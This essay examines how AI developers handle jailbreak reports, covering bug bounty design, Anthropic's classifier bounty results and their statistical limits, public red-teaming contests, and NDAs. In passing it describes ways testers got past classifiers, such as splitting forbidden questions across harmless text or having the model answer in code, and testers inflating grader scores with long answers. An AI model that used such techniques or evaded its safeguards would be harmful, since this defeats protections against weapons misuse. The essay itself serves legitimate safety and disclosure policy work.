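Under Anthropic's written policy, its email address accepts jailbreaks of every kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak, which is too strong as a description of that policy. But they also found that they had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams inside companies to get attention for a finding. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for many of the leading developers and has such contacts, but most researchers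 don't.

### Google's case for product feedback

Google defends excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty at more length than most of its competitors. In October 2025 it launched a reward programme for flaws in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data or steal a model's parameters, but not jailbreaks. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's request to report those "via in-product feedback, and not through the VRP", the reward programme. Reports should include the model used, the context and other technical details.

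Google reasons that a reward programme suits distinct flaws that an engineer can confirm and fix, after which the company pays the finder. Changing a model's willingness to produce harmful content, in Google's view, "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In the passages that Piao and colleagues quote, Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. On this view, another jailbreak is useful as data for improving the model but doesn't need a separate response.

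Some of Google's rules are reasonable. In its criteria for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that are already available online, and a later version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still excluded them. A jailbreak that yields only such answers gives an attacker little. A company that promised to investigate and pay for every jailbreak could also soon be overwhelmed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

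Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repair need not take long. They note that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view. Google is right that no repair will end jailbreaking, but a developer can often block the particular method described in a report.

A developer gains from knowing about a flaw even if it can't repair it quickly, because it can search its records for other people using the same method and suspend their accounts. If repairs are slow, the developer has good reason not to promise a fix by a certain date, but it should still acknowledge the report.

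The two writers also tried two of Google's channels. The first was the thumbs-down button beneath an answer, which lets the user label the answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or report that the model "Took a harmful action". They got no acknowledgement and could not track their report. The second was a form for reporting legal problems, which asks the user to explain why the content is unlawful in their country. It carries a notice that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

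The more serious defect is that neither channel had a place to describe the jailbreak itself. A universal jailbreak is a method, and a single bad answer reveals only part of it. Google's staff might reconstruct the method from the conversation if they look at it closely. But a thumbs-down on a dangerous weapons answer arrives by the same route as complaints about offensive jokes, and nothing marks it as urgent. The test showed that people who send such reports cannot find out whether Google ignores them, but it did not show that Google does.

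### A report that went unanswered

A dedicated address for jailbreak reports would solve the problem of describing the method, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly the company xAI, has one. In its security.txt file, xAI directed reporters to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to its AI safety team, separately from its paid bounty. The file expired in June 2026, but the bounty's terms still listed the same address that August.

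In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. When he and Gleave published their essay ten months later, the only reply he reported was an automated response.

This is one case, told by someone campaigning for better channels. The company may still have acted, since an employee could have read the email and blocked the method without replying. But Barton-Cooper had followed the published instructions and supplied strong evidence of a danger that every leading developer takes seriously. If a report like that gets no human reply, a less experienced finder has little reason to expect one. Without a reply, the finder also can't judge when it is safe to discuss the flaw in public.

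Piao and colleagues recall that, before chatbots became popular, Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may leave reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support, while Anthropic lobbied against it. This shows that developers care about liability, but not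 that any of them has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report would also give a developer little protection, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and a court might hold the silence against the developer. It is at least as likely that too few staff are assigned to read the reports.

Someone who reports a jailbreak and gets no answer can try an intermediary. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a bounty of $500 to $1,000 for getting past the guardrails of different companies' models. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to use FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, though developers decide whether to cooperate. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of reporting them.

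## Bug bounties for jailbreaks and what their results show

Someone who emails a jailbreak to a developer may never get an answer. A bug bounty should work better, because the developer commits to reading reports that meet its conditions and paying for the good ones. The developer also decides beforehand what counts as a valid finding. Ordinary software bounties usually accept any serious flaw in a listed product, but most jailbreak bounties are more like an exam, with set questions, a pass mark and a prize. The number of jailbreaks testers find therefore depends partly on how the developer designs the bounty.

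### How a jailbreak bounty is built

The developer first chooses a short list of questions that its model should refuse to answer, so that it doesn't have to argue with each claimant about whether a jailbreak is universal. For the bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions themselves revealed nothing dangerous. Testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all ten.

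Some questions are much easier to unblock than others. More than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest of the ten, but only four did for the hardest. The number of questions also matters. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on any given question, and the questions are independent, it would clear a list of ten about 11% of the time and a list of five about 33% of the time. OpenAI's biology bounties had ten questions in 2025 and five in spring 2026. If the questions were equally hard, the shorter list made the prize easier to win, so a win would be weaker evidence that the jailbreak was universal, and a round with no winner would be stronger evidence that the safeguards worked.

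The developer also has to decide how detailed an answer must be to count as a success, and that choice affects how worrying the results look. Anthropic accepted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, nine reports contained successful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had successful answers to more than five.

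OpenAI's rules put more weight on how the tester gets the answers. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer every question from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A tester who got the same information with a different approach for each question would miss the top prize. The rule favours attacks that are easy to copy and hard to notice, which are probably the ones OpenAI most needs to hear about. But a patient attacker has no reason to stick to one prompt.

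Anthropic uses language models to grade the answers testers get. A model without safeguards answers each question several times, and another model turns those answers into a list of key points. A grader then counts how many of these points appear in the tester's answer. Testers were better at fooling the grader than at getting past the classifiers. Some got the model to write very long answers, which scored higher because of their length. Others reworded the question so innocently that the reply was technical but of little use to a criminal. The researchers concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores implied.

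The grader also made mistakes that hurt testers. In a public demo in February 2025, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic calculated that regrading everything would have changed 0.26% of the results. Most affected testers had resubmitted.

Rewards influence what testers look for. In the original bounty, Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it later raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer at least 75% as detailed as the unprotected model's. Testers now have more reason to develop a promising method further, but less reason to write up a method that works on only a few questions if they can't improve it.

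OpenAI's early bounties paid the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. After that, a tester with a completely different jailbreak could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, even though OpenAI would need to fix that jailbreak too.

#### Who may take part, and when

Most jailbreak bounties admit only people the developer has vetted. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explains that a small group lets staff refine the process and answer submissions promptly. Vetting presumably also keeps dangerous material among fewer people. For its classifier bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

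Asking applicants for relevant experience, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, can exclude good testers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer in the company's original public contest was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. The lawyer might not have had the experience that Anthropic and OpenAI ask for.

Anthropic suspected that some vetted participants were using their free access to Claude for things other than testing, so it counted only queries from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. It later replaced the free credits with access to a special version of the model, partly to prevent such use.

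A bounty can cover an unreleased system or a live one. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 bounties tested safeguards it had not yet deployed, so it could fix flaws before attackers could use them. OpenAI opened its first biology bounty after deploying the model. Testing a live product helps because testers face the same system as attackers, whereas a prototype may have different classifiers, settings or bugs.

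Programming errors in a safeguard system can matter as much as its classifiers. One report in Anthropic's first classifier bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a programming error. The error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and retraining the classifier would not have fixed it.

### The main bounties since 2023

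OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic began offering rewards for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. In May 2025, it ran another round to test the classifiers it was preparing for its more capable models, and it moved the participants on to Claude Opus 4 when the round ended (Anthropic, 2025).

OpenAI's jailbreak bounties have all concerned biology, or biology and chemistry. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. A round for GPT-5 followed within weeks. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, and not in ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent in July, it doubled the reward.

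| Opened | Run by | Target | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards, for weapons and hacking | $15,000 | By invitation |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Public demo, eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | Anyone |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | By invitation |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, ten questions | $25,000 | Vetted |
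| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, ten questions | $25,000 | Vetted |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Vetted |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | Vetted |

The OpenAI dates are for the opening of applications, and testing in 2025 started between twelve days and three weeks later.

Rewards for jailbreaks have more than tripled in two years but are still below the maximum for conventional software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that this maximum is a base payment of up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus, and that only exceptional findings qualify. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

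OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, open since March 2026, excludes jailbreaks by default, so its results reveal almost nothing about how hard jailbreaks are to find. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that the programme had rewarded six reports, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. The essay suggests that the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also that too few people may know of the programme or that OpenAI may interpret its rules strictly.

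The biology bounties should be more informative, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of the standing programme whether anyone had won an earlier prize. Most of the useful published results come from Anthropic.

### What testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

The first results, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, seem to come from the bounty announced in August 2024, since the top reward and the partner company, HackerOne, are the same. Over two months, 183 active testers submitted 113 reports. Anthropic paid them $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about their working hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

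Anthropic estimated that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It counted the blocks of time when each tester used the system, then corrected the totals with the survey answers. Testers may have overstated how long they worked, so the true figure could be lower.

Anthropic gave testers some help that criminals would lack. It described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. But the system they were attacking was far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's website. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers this strict could withstand a lot of skilled effort.

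#### The public demo

Anthropic opened the next test to anyone. From February 3 to 10, 2025, 339 people tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They had more than 300,000 chats and worked for about 3,700 hours.

Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because the entrant fed the model parts of one answer and changed the approach for some questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four entrants $55,000 in total. The prizes may have attracted better testers, or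 the successful attacks may have taken about a week to develop.

Chance could explain why testers found a universal jailbreak in the demo after finding none in the bounty, even if the defences had not become weaker. If testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, there is still a 28% chance that they will find none in 4,720 hours. The questions and system settings also differed.

#### Four systems compared

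*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four later systems. It calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets a system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. It calls an attack universal if it gets answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of which universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
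| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is the most surprising because testers found four universal jailbreaks in a system with the same basic design as the one that had survived the first bounty. They reported that this took 27 hours on average. A likely reason is that Anthropic had now set the classifiers to refuse very little ordinary traffic, though testers had also had time to learn how the design worked. They hid pieces of a forbidden question across harmless text, or had the model answer in a kind of code that the output classifier could not interpret by itself. These tricks were harder against a system in which one classifier read both sides of the conversation, and the only universal jailbreak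 of that system took 100 hours.

Successful attacks vary in how useful they are because they can make the model's answers less accurate. The researchers used hard science questions to test two attacks that relied on splitting up the request and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between those scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

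Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That rate, about 0.005 per thousand queries, was the lowest of the four, but it rests on one event. If the final system had been as easy to break as the one in the top row, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been as easy to break as the third system, that chance would have been 48%. So the bounty gives moderate evidence that the final system is stronger than the oldest design, but hardly any that it is stronger than its immediate predecessor. The final system was much cheaper to run, however, and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

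### What a clean result shows

At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak for hacking in over 1,000 hours of testing. The number of hours lets us estimate how much this result rules out.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To get an upper limit, take the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

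e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*T*

With *T* = 1,000, the limit is three jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or about one per 333 hours. At any higher rate, a clean result would have been quite unlikely. The true rate might be far lower, and the test cannot distinguish one jailbreak per 400 hours from one per 40,000.

One person would need about eight weeks of full-time work to put in 333 hours, but the many people who might attack a popular model could together do it quickly. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours a month trying, they would put in 10,000 hours. At the limiting rate of one universal jailbreak per 333 hours, they would find about 30 a month, and at a tenth of that rate they would find about three.

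The same method gives limits for the other tests. The calculation for the demo is slightly different because there was one find.

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,600 hours |
| Public demo | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Final system in the 2026 paper | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
| Fable 5, hacking | 1,000 | 0 | One per 333 hours |

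The demo, in which a team won the prize, sets a tighter limit than the clean test of Fable 5. These limits depend mostly on how long people tested, so the difference doesn't mean that Fable 5 had weaker safeguards. A developer that announces a clean result after a short test has therefore shown less than one that announces a single find after a long test.

#### Why attackers may do better than testers

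The calculation wrongly assumes that attackers resemble the testers and that everyone's hours are equally productive. Suppose that one tester in a hundred can break a model, always within ten hours, and the rest never can. If 50 people each spend 20 hours on a bounty, they work 1,000 hours in total, but there is about a 60% chance that none of them can break the model. Doubling the number of testers would cut that chance to 37%, while doubling everyone's hours would not change it.

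There is direct evidence that skill matters this much. In 569,000 queries, bounty testers found no universal jailbreak of the third system in the 2026 paper. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. For Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

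The time each tester spends matters too. Testers averaged about 26 hours each in the first bounty and 11 in the demo, while some successful attacks on later systems took 30 to 100 hours. A thousand hours split among a hundred people might never uncover an attack that takes one person 50 hours to build. A criminal group that badly wants a jailbreak can keep working for longer than these testers did.

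Defenders have some advantages on a live product that they lacked in the demo. An automated grader immediately told demo participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a novice trying to make a weapon might find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update its defences. These advantages would slow an attacker down, perhaps considerably, but they matter less against one who knows the subject well enough to judge the answers.

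#### Fable 5 after its release

Several people reported getting past Fable 5's safeguards within days. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In its view, Pliny had got the model to stop refusing but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

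0DIN, which runs its own bounty for AI flaws, announced that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such counts, and a technique can defeat some of a model's guardrails without being universal in Anthropic's sense. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported, which led to the model's suspension, was even narrower. It got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could demonstrate the exploit.

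The bounty was for universal jailbreaks, so none of these reports contradicts its result. But the result is weak evidence about the smaller failures that caused the problems in June. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that still nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. By then, the public had had access to the model for only about three days before its suspension, while expert testers continued their work.

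### Public contests

In a public contest, a company that does not make the models sets the tasks and offers prizes. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run the best-known contests since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the first one could jailbreak models from every developer. They often broke open models from Chinese companies in minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

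Such contests let people compare developers, which a company's own bounty does not. They also attract people who might not pass vetting. Gray Swan counts about 15,000 members in its online community. Its public contests use only models with safeguards in place. Contests with unprotected models are private, and their participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements.

Gray Swan's largest contest, which concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, opened on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The company planned to release new tasks each week until November 2. Contests with prizes this large may draw skilled people away from jailbreaking, or train people who later take it up.

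Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has added beginners' exercises and training certificates in response. If several developers recruit the same few experts for their bounties, finding no jailbreaks may only mean that those experts were busy with another company's model.

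### Narrow scope, short windows and few published results

When Anthropic announced its first classifier results, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the aim of finding a single universal jailbreak, arguing that one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's researchers had a good reason for this aim, since universal jailbreaks are the most dangerous kind. The criticism also applies better to how Anthropic presented the result than to the bounty itself. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes and could study those attacks. Its later decision to pay less for narrower attacks somewhat strengthens Willison's point.

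The choice of subjects is harder to defend. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, but its standing programme offers nothing for one in hacking. OpenAI treats both as serious risks and has the money to pay for both, though biology may deserve priority because the worst case is so bad. Anthropic has used a bounty to test Fable 5's defences against hacking, but the HackerOne programme it opened later appears to be unpaid.

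Bounties have also been short. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic's May 2025 round was open for only about a week. Even a tester working on nothing else would have struggled to complete a 100-hour attack in that time. Testing should continue after a model's release because attackers keep working, although developers also need answers before release and their staff can properly assess only so many submissions at once. This criticism now applies much less, since Anthropic moved its participants straight on to a new programme and OpenAI's bounty is now permanent. However, OpenAI keeps changing which models its bounty covers. On July 27, 2026, it ended testing on GPT-5.5, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. Testers have little reason to look for jailbreaks in an older model once it has left the programme, even if customers are still using it.

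The same essay recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, so that researchers can see what is worth submitting and whether the company pays fairly. Publishing a working jailbreak would be reckless, and even a partial description might help someone reconstruct it, but developers should still disclose the number of participants, the hours they worked, the number of reports they sent, the pass rule and the amount they were paid. Anthropic published nearly all of this for its early classifier tests, without obvious harm. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 gave only the hours and the result. Without the number of testers and the pass rule, outsiders cannot tell whether 1,000 hours meant ten specialists working for weeks or several hundred people trying familiar tricks for an afternoon.

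The essay also calls for developers to study whether their bounties help at all, and acknowledges that they might not. A developer could begin by recording how it first learned of each serious jailbreak and how many of them its bounty testers had missed.

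## Pay, secrecy terms and legal protection for researchers

Even a well-run bounty misses the jailbreaks that people find but don't submit. Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the developer, publish it, sell it or say nothing. The table compares what each choice means for the finder.

| Choice | Money | Credit | When the developer learns | Main risk to the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
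| Report to a paid bounty | Up to $50,000 if the finding qualifies | Little while an NDA applies | When staff read the report | Rejection, with no right to publish |
| Report to an unpaid channel | None | Sometimes, after a fix | When staff read the report | No reply |
| Publish | None directly | Immediate | At the same time as attackers | Account ban or legal action |
| Sell to criminals | Whatever the buyer pays | None | Perhaps never | Prosecution |
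| Stay silent | None | None | Only from someone else | Almost none |

### Money and credit

Most testers earn little from bounties, despite large top rewards. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, testers shared $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. Participants in the public demo averaged about $15 an hour, but four entrants took all the prize money.

Someone deciding whether to look for a jailbreak has to consider the chance of failing. If an attack takes 100 hours to develop and has a one-in-ten chance of winning $50,000, the work is worth $50 an hour on average. If there is also a 50% chance that the AI developer rejects a working attack, because a rule was unclear or another tester got there first, the average drops to $25. Removing that doubt would bring it back to $50, and so would doubling the prize.

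People who publish a jailbreak get attention instead of money. On August 6, 2025, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had jailbroken gpt-oss, OpenAI's newly released pair of models. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge alongside the release, so Pliny could have submitted his findings privately. Keeping the jailbreak secret would have helped less than usual, because the models are open-weight.

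Some people publish because they don't know that they can report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the research behind a reporting tool of the same name, reports that many of the AI researchers the team spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. The team also compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous, which matters to someone who works under a pseudonym, as Pliny does. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models usually has to fill in a separate form for each, whereas a post on X takes a minute and reaches all of the companies, as well as attackers.

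Others publish out of frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some finders to do so in retaliation or to force a quick repair. They warn that legal threats and broken promises can lead researchers to publish, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Publication may well speed up a repair, since customers and journalists then know about the flaw too. But if the developer needs 17 days to confirm and fix it, as in the earlier March example, attackers who read the post can exploit the flaw during that time.

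People who don't report a jailbreak avoid the paperwork and legal risk, and they can keep using it, which may matter to a hobbyist who wants to get around refusals he considers silly. Others may avoid bounties because of the contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the website Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Online comments can't show how many capable testers feel this way, and Anthropic's first classifier bounty drew 800 applications.

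### Would a finder sell?

Anthropic has argued that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is dangerous because a malicious researcher might then sell a jailbreak on a black market. A working jailbreak has value to criminals, who may be the best-paying buyers if the developer pays nothing. By this argument, a developer that wants the jailbreak should offer money too.

This applies only to finders who care a lot about money and little about harm. Most researchers would presumably not sell a weapons jailbreak at any price, so a reward affects how hard they look but not whom they tell. An unscrupulous finder can sell the jailbreak and then report it, and the developer would have no way of knowing about the sale. The bounty would still do some good in that case, because the developer could fix the flaw and the jailbreak would stop working for the buyer.

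It is unclear how much criminals would pay for a jailbreak. The price should be lower because some jailbreaks are free on social media and a jailbreak of a hosted model may stop working the day after the sale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but that doesn't show they bought them. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be far rarer, and a single sale could be disastrous, so paying to prevent one may make sense even if such sales hardly ever happen.

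Someone willing to sell a jailbreak to criminals will also ignore a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). NDAs therefore mainly restrict people who keep their promises, and developers should consider this when deciding how much secrecy to demand.

### The case for secrecy

Both OpenAI and Anthropic require an NDA for their weapons-related bounties. OpenAI stated in the rules for its spring 2026 biology bounty that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, bar participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

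There is a strong basic argument that whoever finds a jailbreak should keep the method secret until the developer's fix is live. The developer needs days or weeks to block a working prompt. If the finder publishes it during that time, people who could never have found it themselves can copy it immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has fixed it.

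But that justifies secrecy only until the jailbreak is fixed, whereas Anthropic's terms explicitly cover jailbreaks it has already resolved. A developer needs further reasons to justify indefinite secrecy.

One reason for secrecy is that the model's answers stay dangerous. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are just as useful to a criminal after the developer has repaired the model. This is a good reason to keep the answers secret permanently, but not to hide the fact that someone found a jailbreak or how long the developer took to fix it.

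The exact prompts may also stay useful after a fix, because a reworded version might get past it or the same prompt might work on another company's model. So the finder should probably keep the full prompts private for a long time. However, if other companies' models are vulnerable, somebody needs to warn those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether people who have signed these NDAs may give that warning, so the NDAs could prolong the danger they are supposed to reduce.

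A developer may have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy too. Anthropic's early bounties tested safeguards that it had not released, and companies routinely ask outsiders to keep quiet about unfinished products, but that reason no longer applies once the product is released. A developer that reuses its test questions also doesn't want former participants to reveal them, though that justifies keeping only the questions secret.

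Permanent secrecy also stops outsiders from telling anyone when a fix has failed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises a complaint by a researcher who, with colleagues at CERT, described seven ways to jailbreak language models in July. Two of them worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. The researcher says that exactly the same prompts still worked when he later retried one, and that Anthropic did not answer his reports. This is a second-hand summary of one side's account, and "resolved" may only have meant that staff had closed the file. But if he had found the jailbreak through Anthropic's weapons bounty, its terms would have barred him from saying any of this publicly without the company's consent.

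Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to announce that their models survived outside testing, so they have a motive to keep successful attacks quiet. Anthropic did publish the universal jailbreak from its own public demo and the four that testers found in a later system. But the company decides which failures to publish, and a tester who disagrees can't correct its account.

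Anthropic's terms for ordinary software flaws were much friendlier. In the disclosure policy that it closed in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it fully supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing, to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. It also promised never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers had to wait for written notice from Anthropic before publishing, and the policy set no deadline for giving it, so a company acting in bad faith could have delayed publication indefinitely.

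Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to NDAs in bounties generally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the finder may not get paid. Testers who sign do get benefits such as free access to the model or details of how its safeguards work. The objection is stronger when anyone can attack the live model from an ordinary account, because a tester who signs then gives up the right to publish in return for little more than a chance at the prize. If the developer rejects the finding, the tester gets no money and still can't discuss it.

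### An embargo with exceptions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. Their NDA would require researchers to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but would let them describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also report the flaw to government bodies and any other developer whose models were affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent organisation to handle such reports.

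The time limit matters because some companies don't fix reported flaws. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI products in August 2025. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that in "an alarming number of cases" the company had not fixed the flaw within the 90 or 120 days it had been given. Rehberger published those flaws anyway, as is customary in software security. If he had signed an NDA with no end date, the companies would have had less reason to hurry, and their customers would not have known they were at risk. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, well within a 90-day limit.

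The flaws Rehberger found were prompt injections, however, and his approach doesn't transfer easily to weapons jailbreaks. Customers who read about an unfixed prompt injection can stop using the product, but that wouldn't protect them from a stranger who uses a jailbreak to get help with a nerve agent. If the deadline for a weapons jailbreak passes without a fix, the finder should not publish the method. It would be better to tell a government body and announce only that the developer has left a serious jailbreak unfixed. This would put pressure on the company without giving attackers a prompt to copy, though they would learn that a jailbreak exists.

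The exceptions also carry risks. Each extra person who knows a jailbreak could leak it, and telling a government can have bigger consequences than the finder intended, as happened with Fable 5. According to Moussouris, as relayed by Willison (2026), the model refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, but it agreed to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, working manually in several steps. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. A researcher with a similarly modest finding might now hesitate to tell any government.

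A strict NDA takes away a finder's choice of whether to tell a government about a jailbreak. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 already has no NDA and lets finders warn other companies. Weapons jailbreaks may need tighter rules, but Anthropic could allow the same warnings in its weapons bounty while still forbidding participants to publish any prompt or answer.

### Legal risks for researchers

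A researcher who tests a model without joining a bounty usually breaks its terms of use, because developers forbid people to seek harmful answers. The most likely penalty is an account ban. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrated flaws. Such a threat can deter researchers even if the company never carries it out, which makes its effect hard to measure. A ban stops researchers from checking whether a fix works, and it can harm those who use the model in their job.

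Developers have good reason to ban people who try to jailbreak their models. Bans slow attackers down, and a researcher's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. If a developer exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers could avoid bans by making the same claim.

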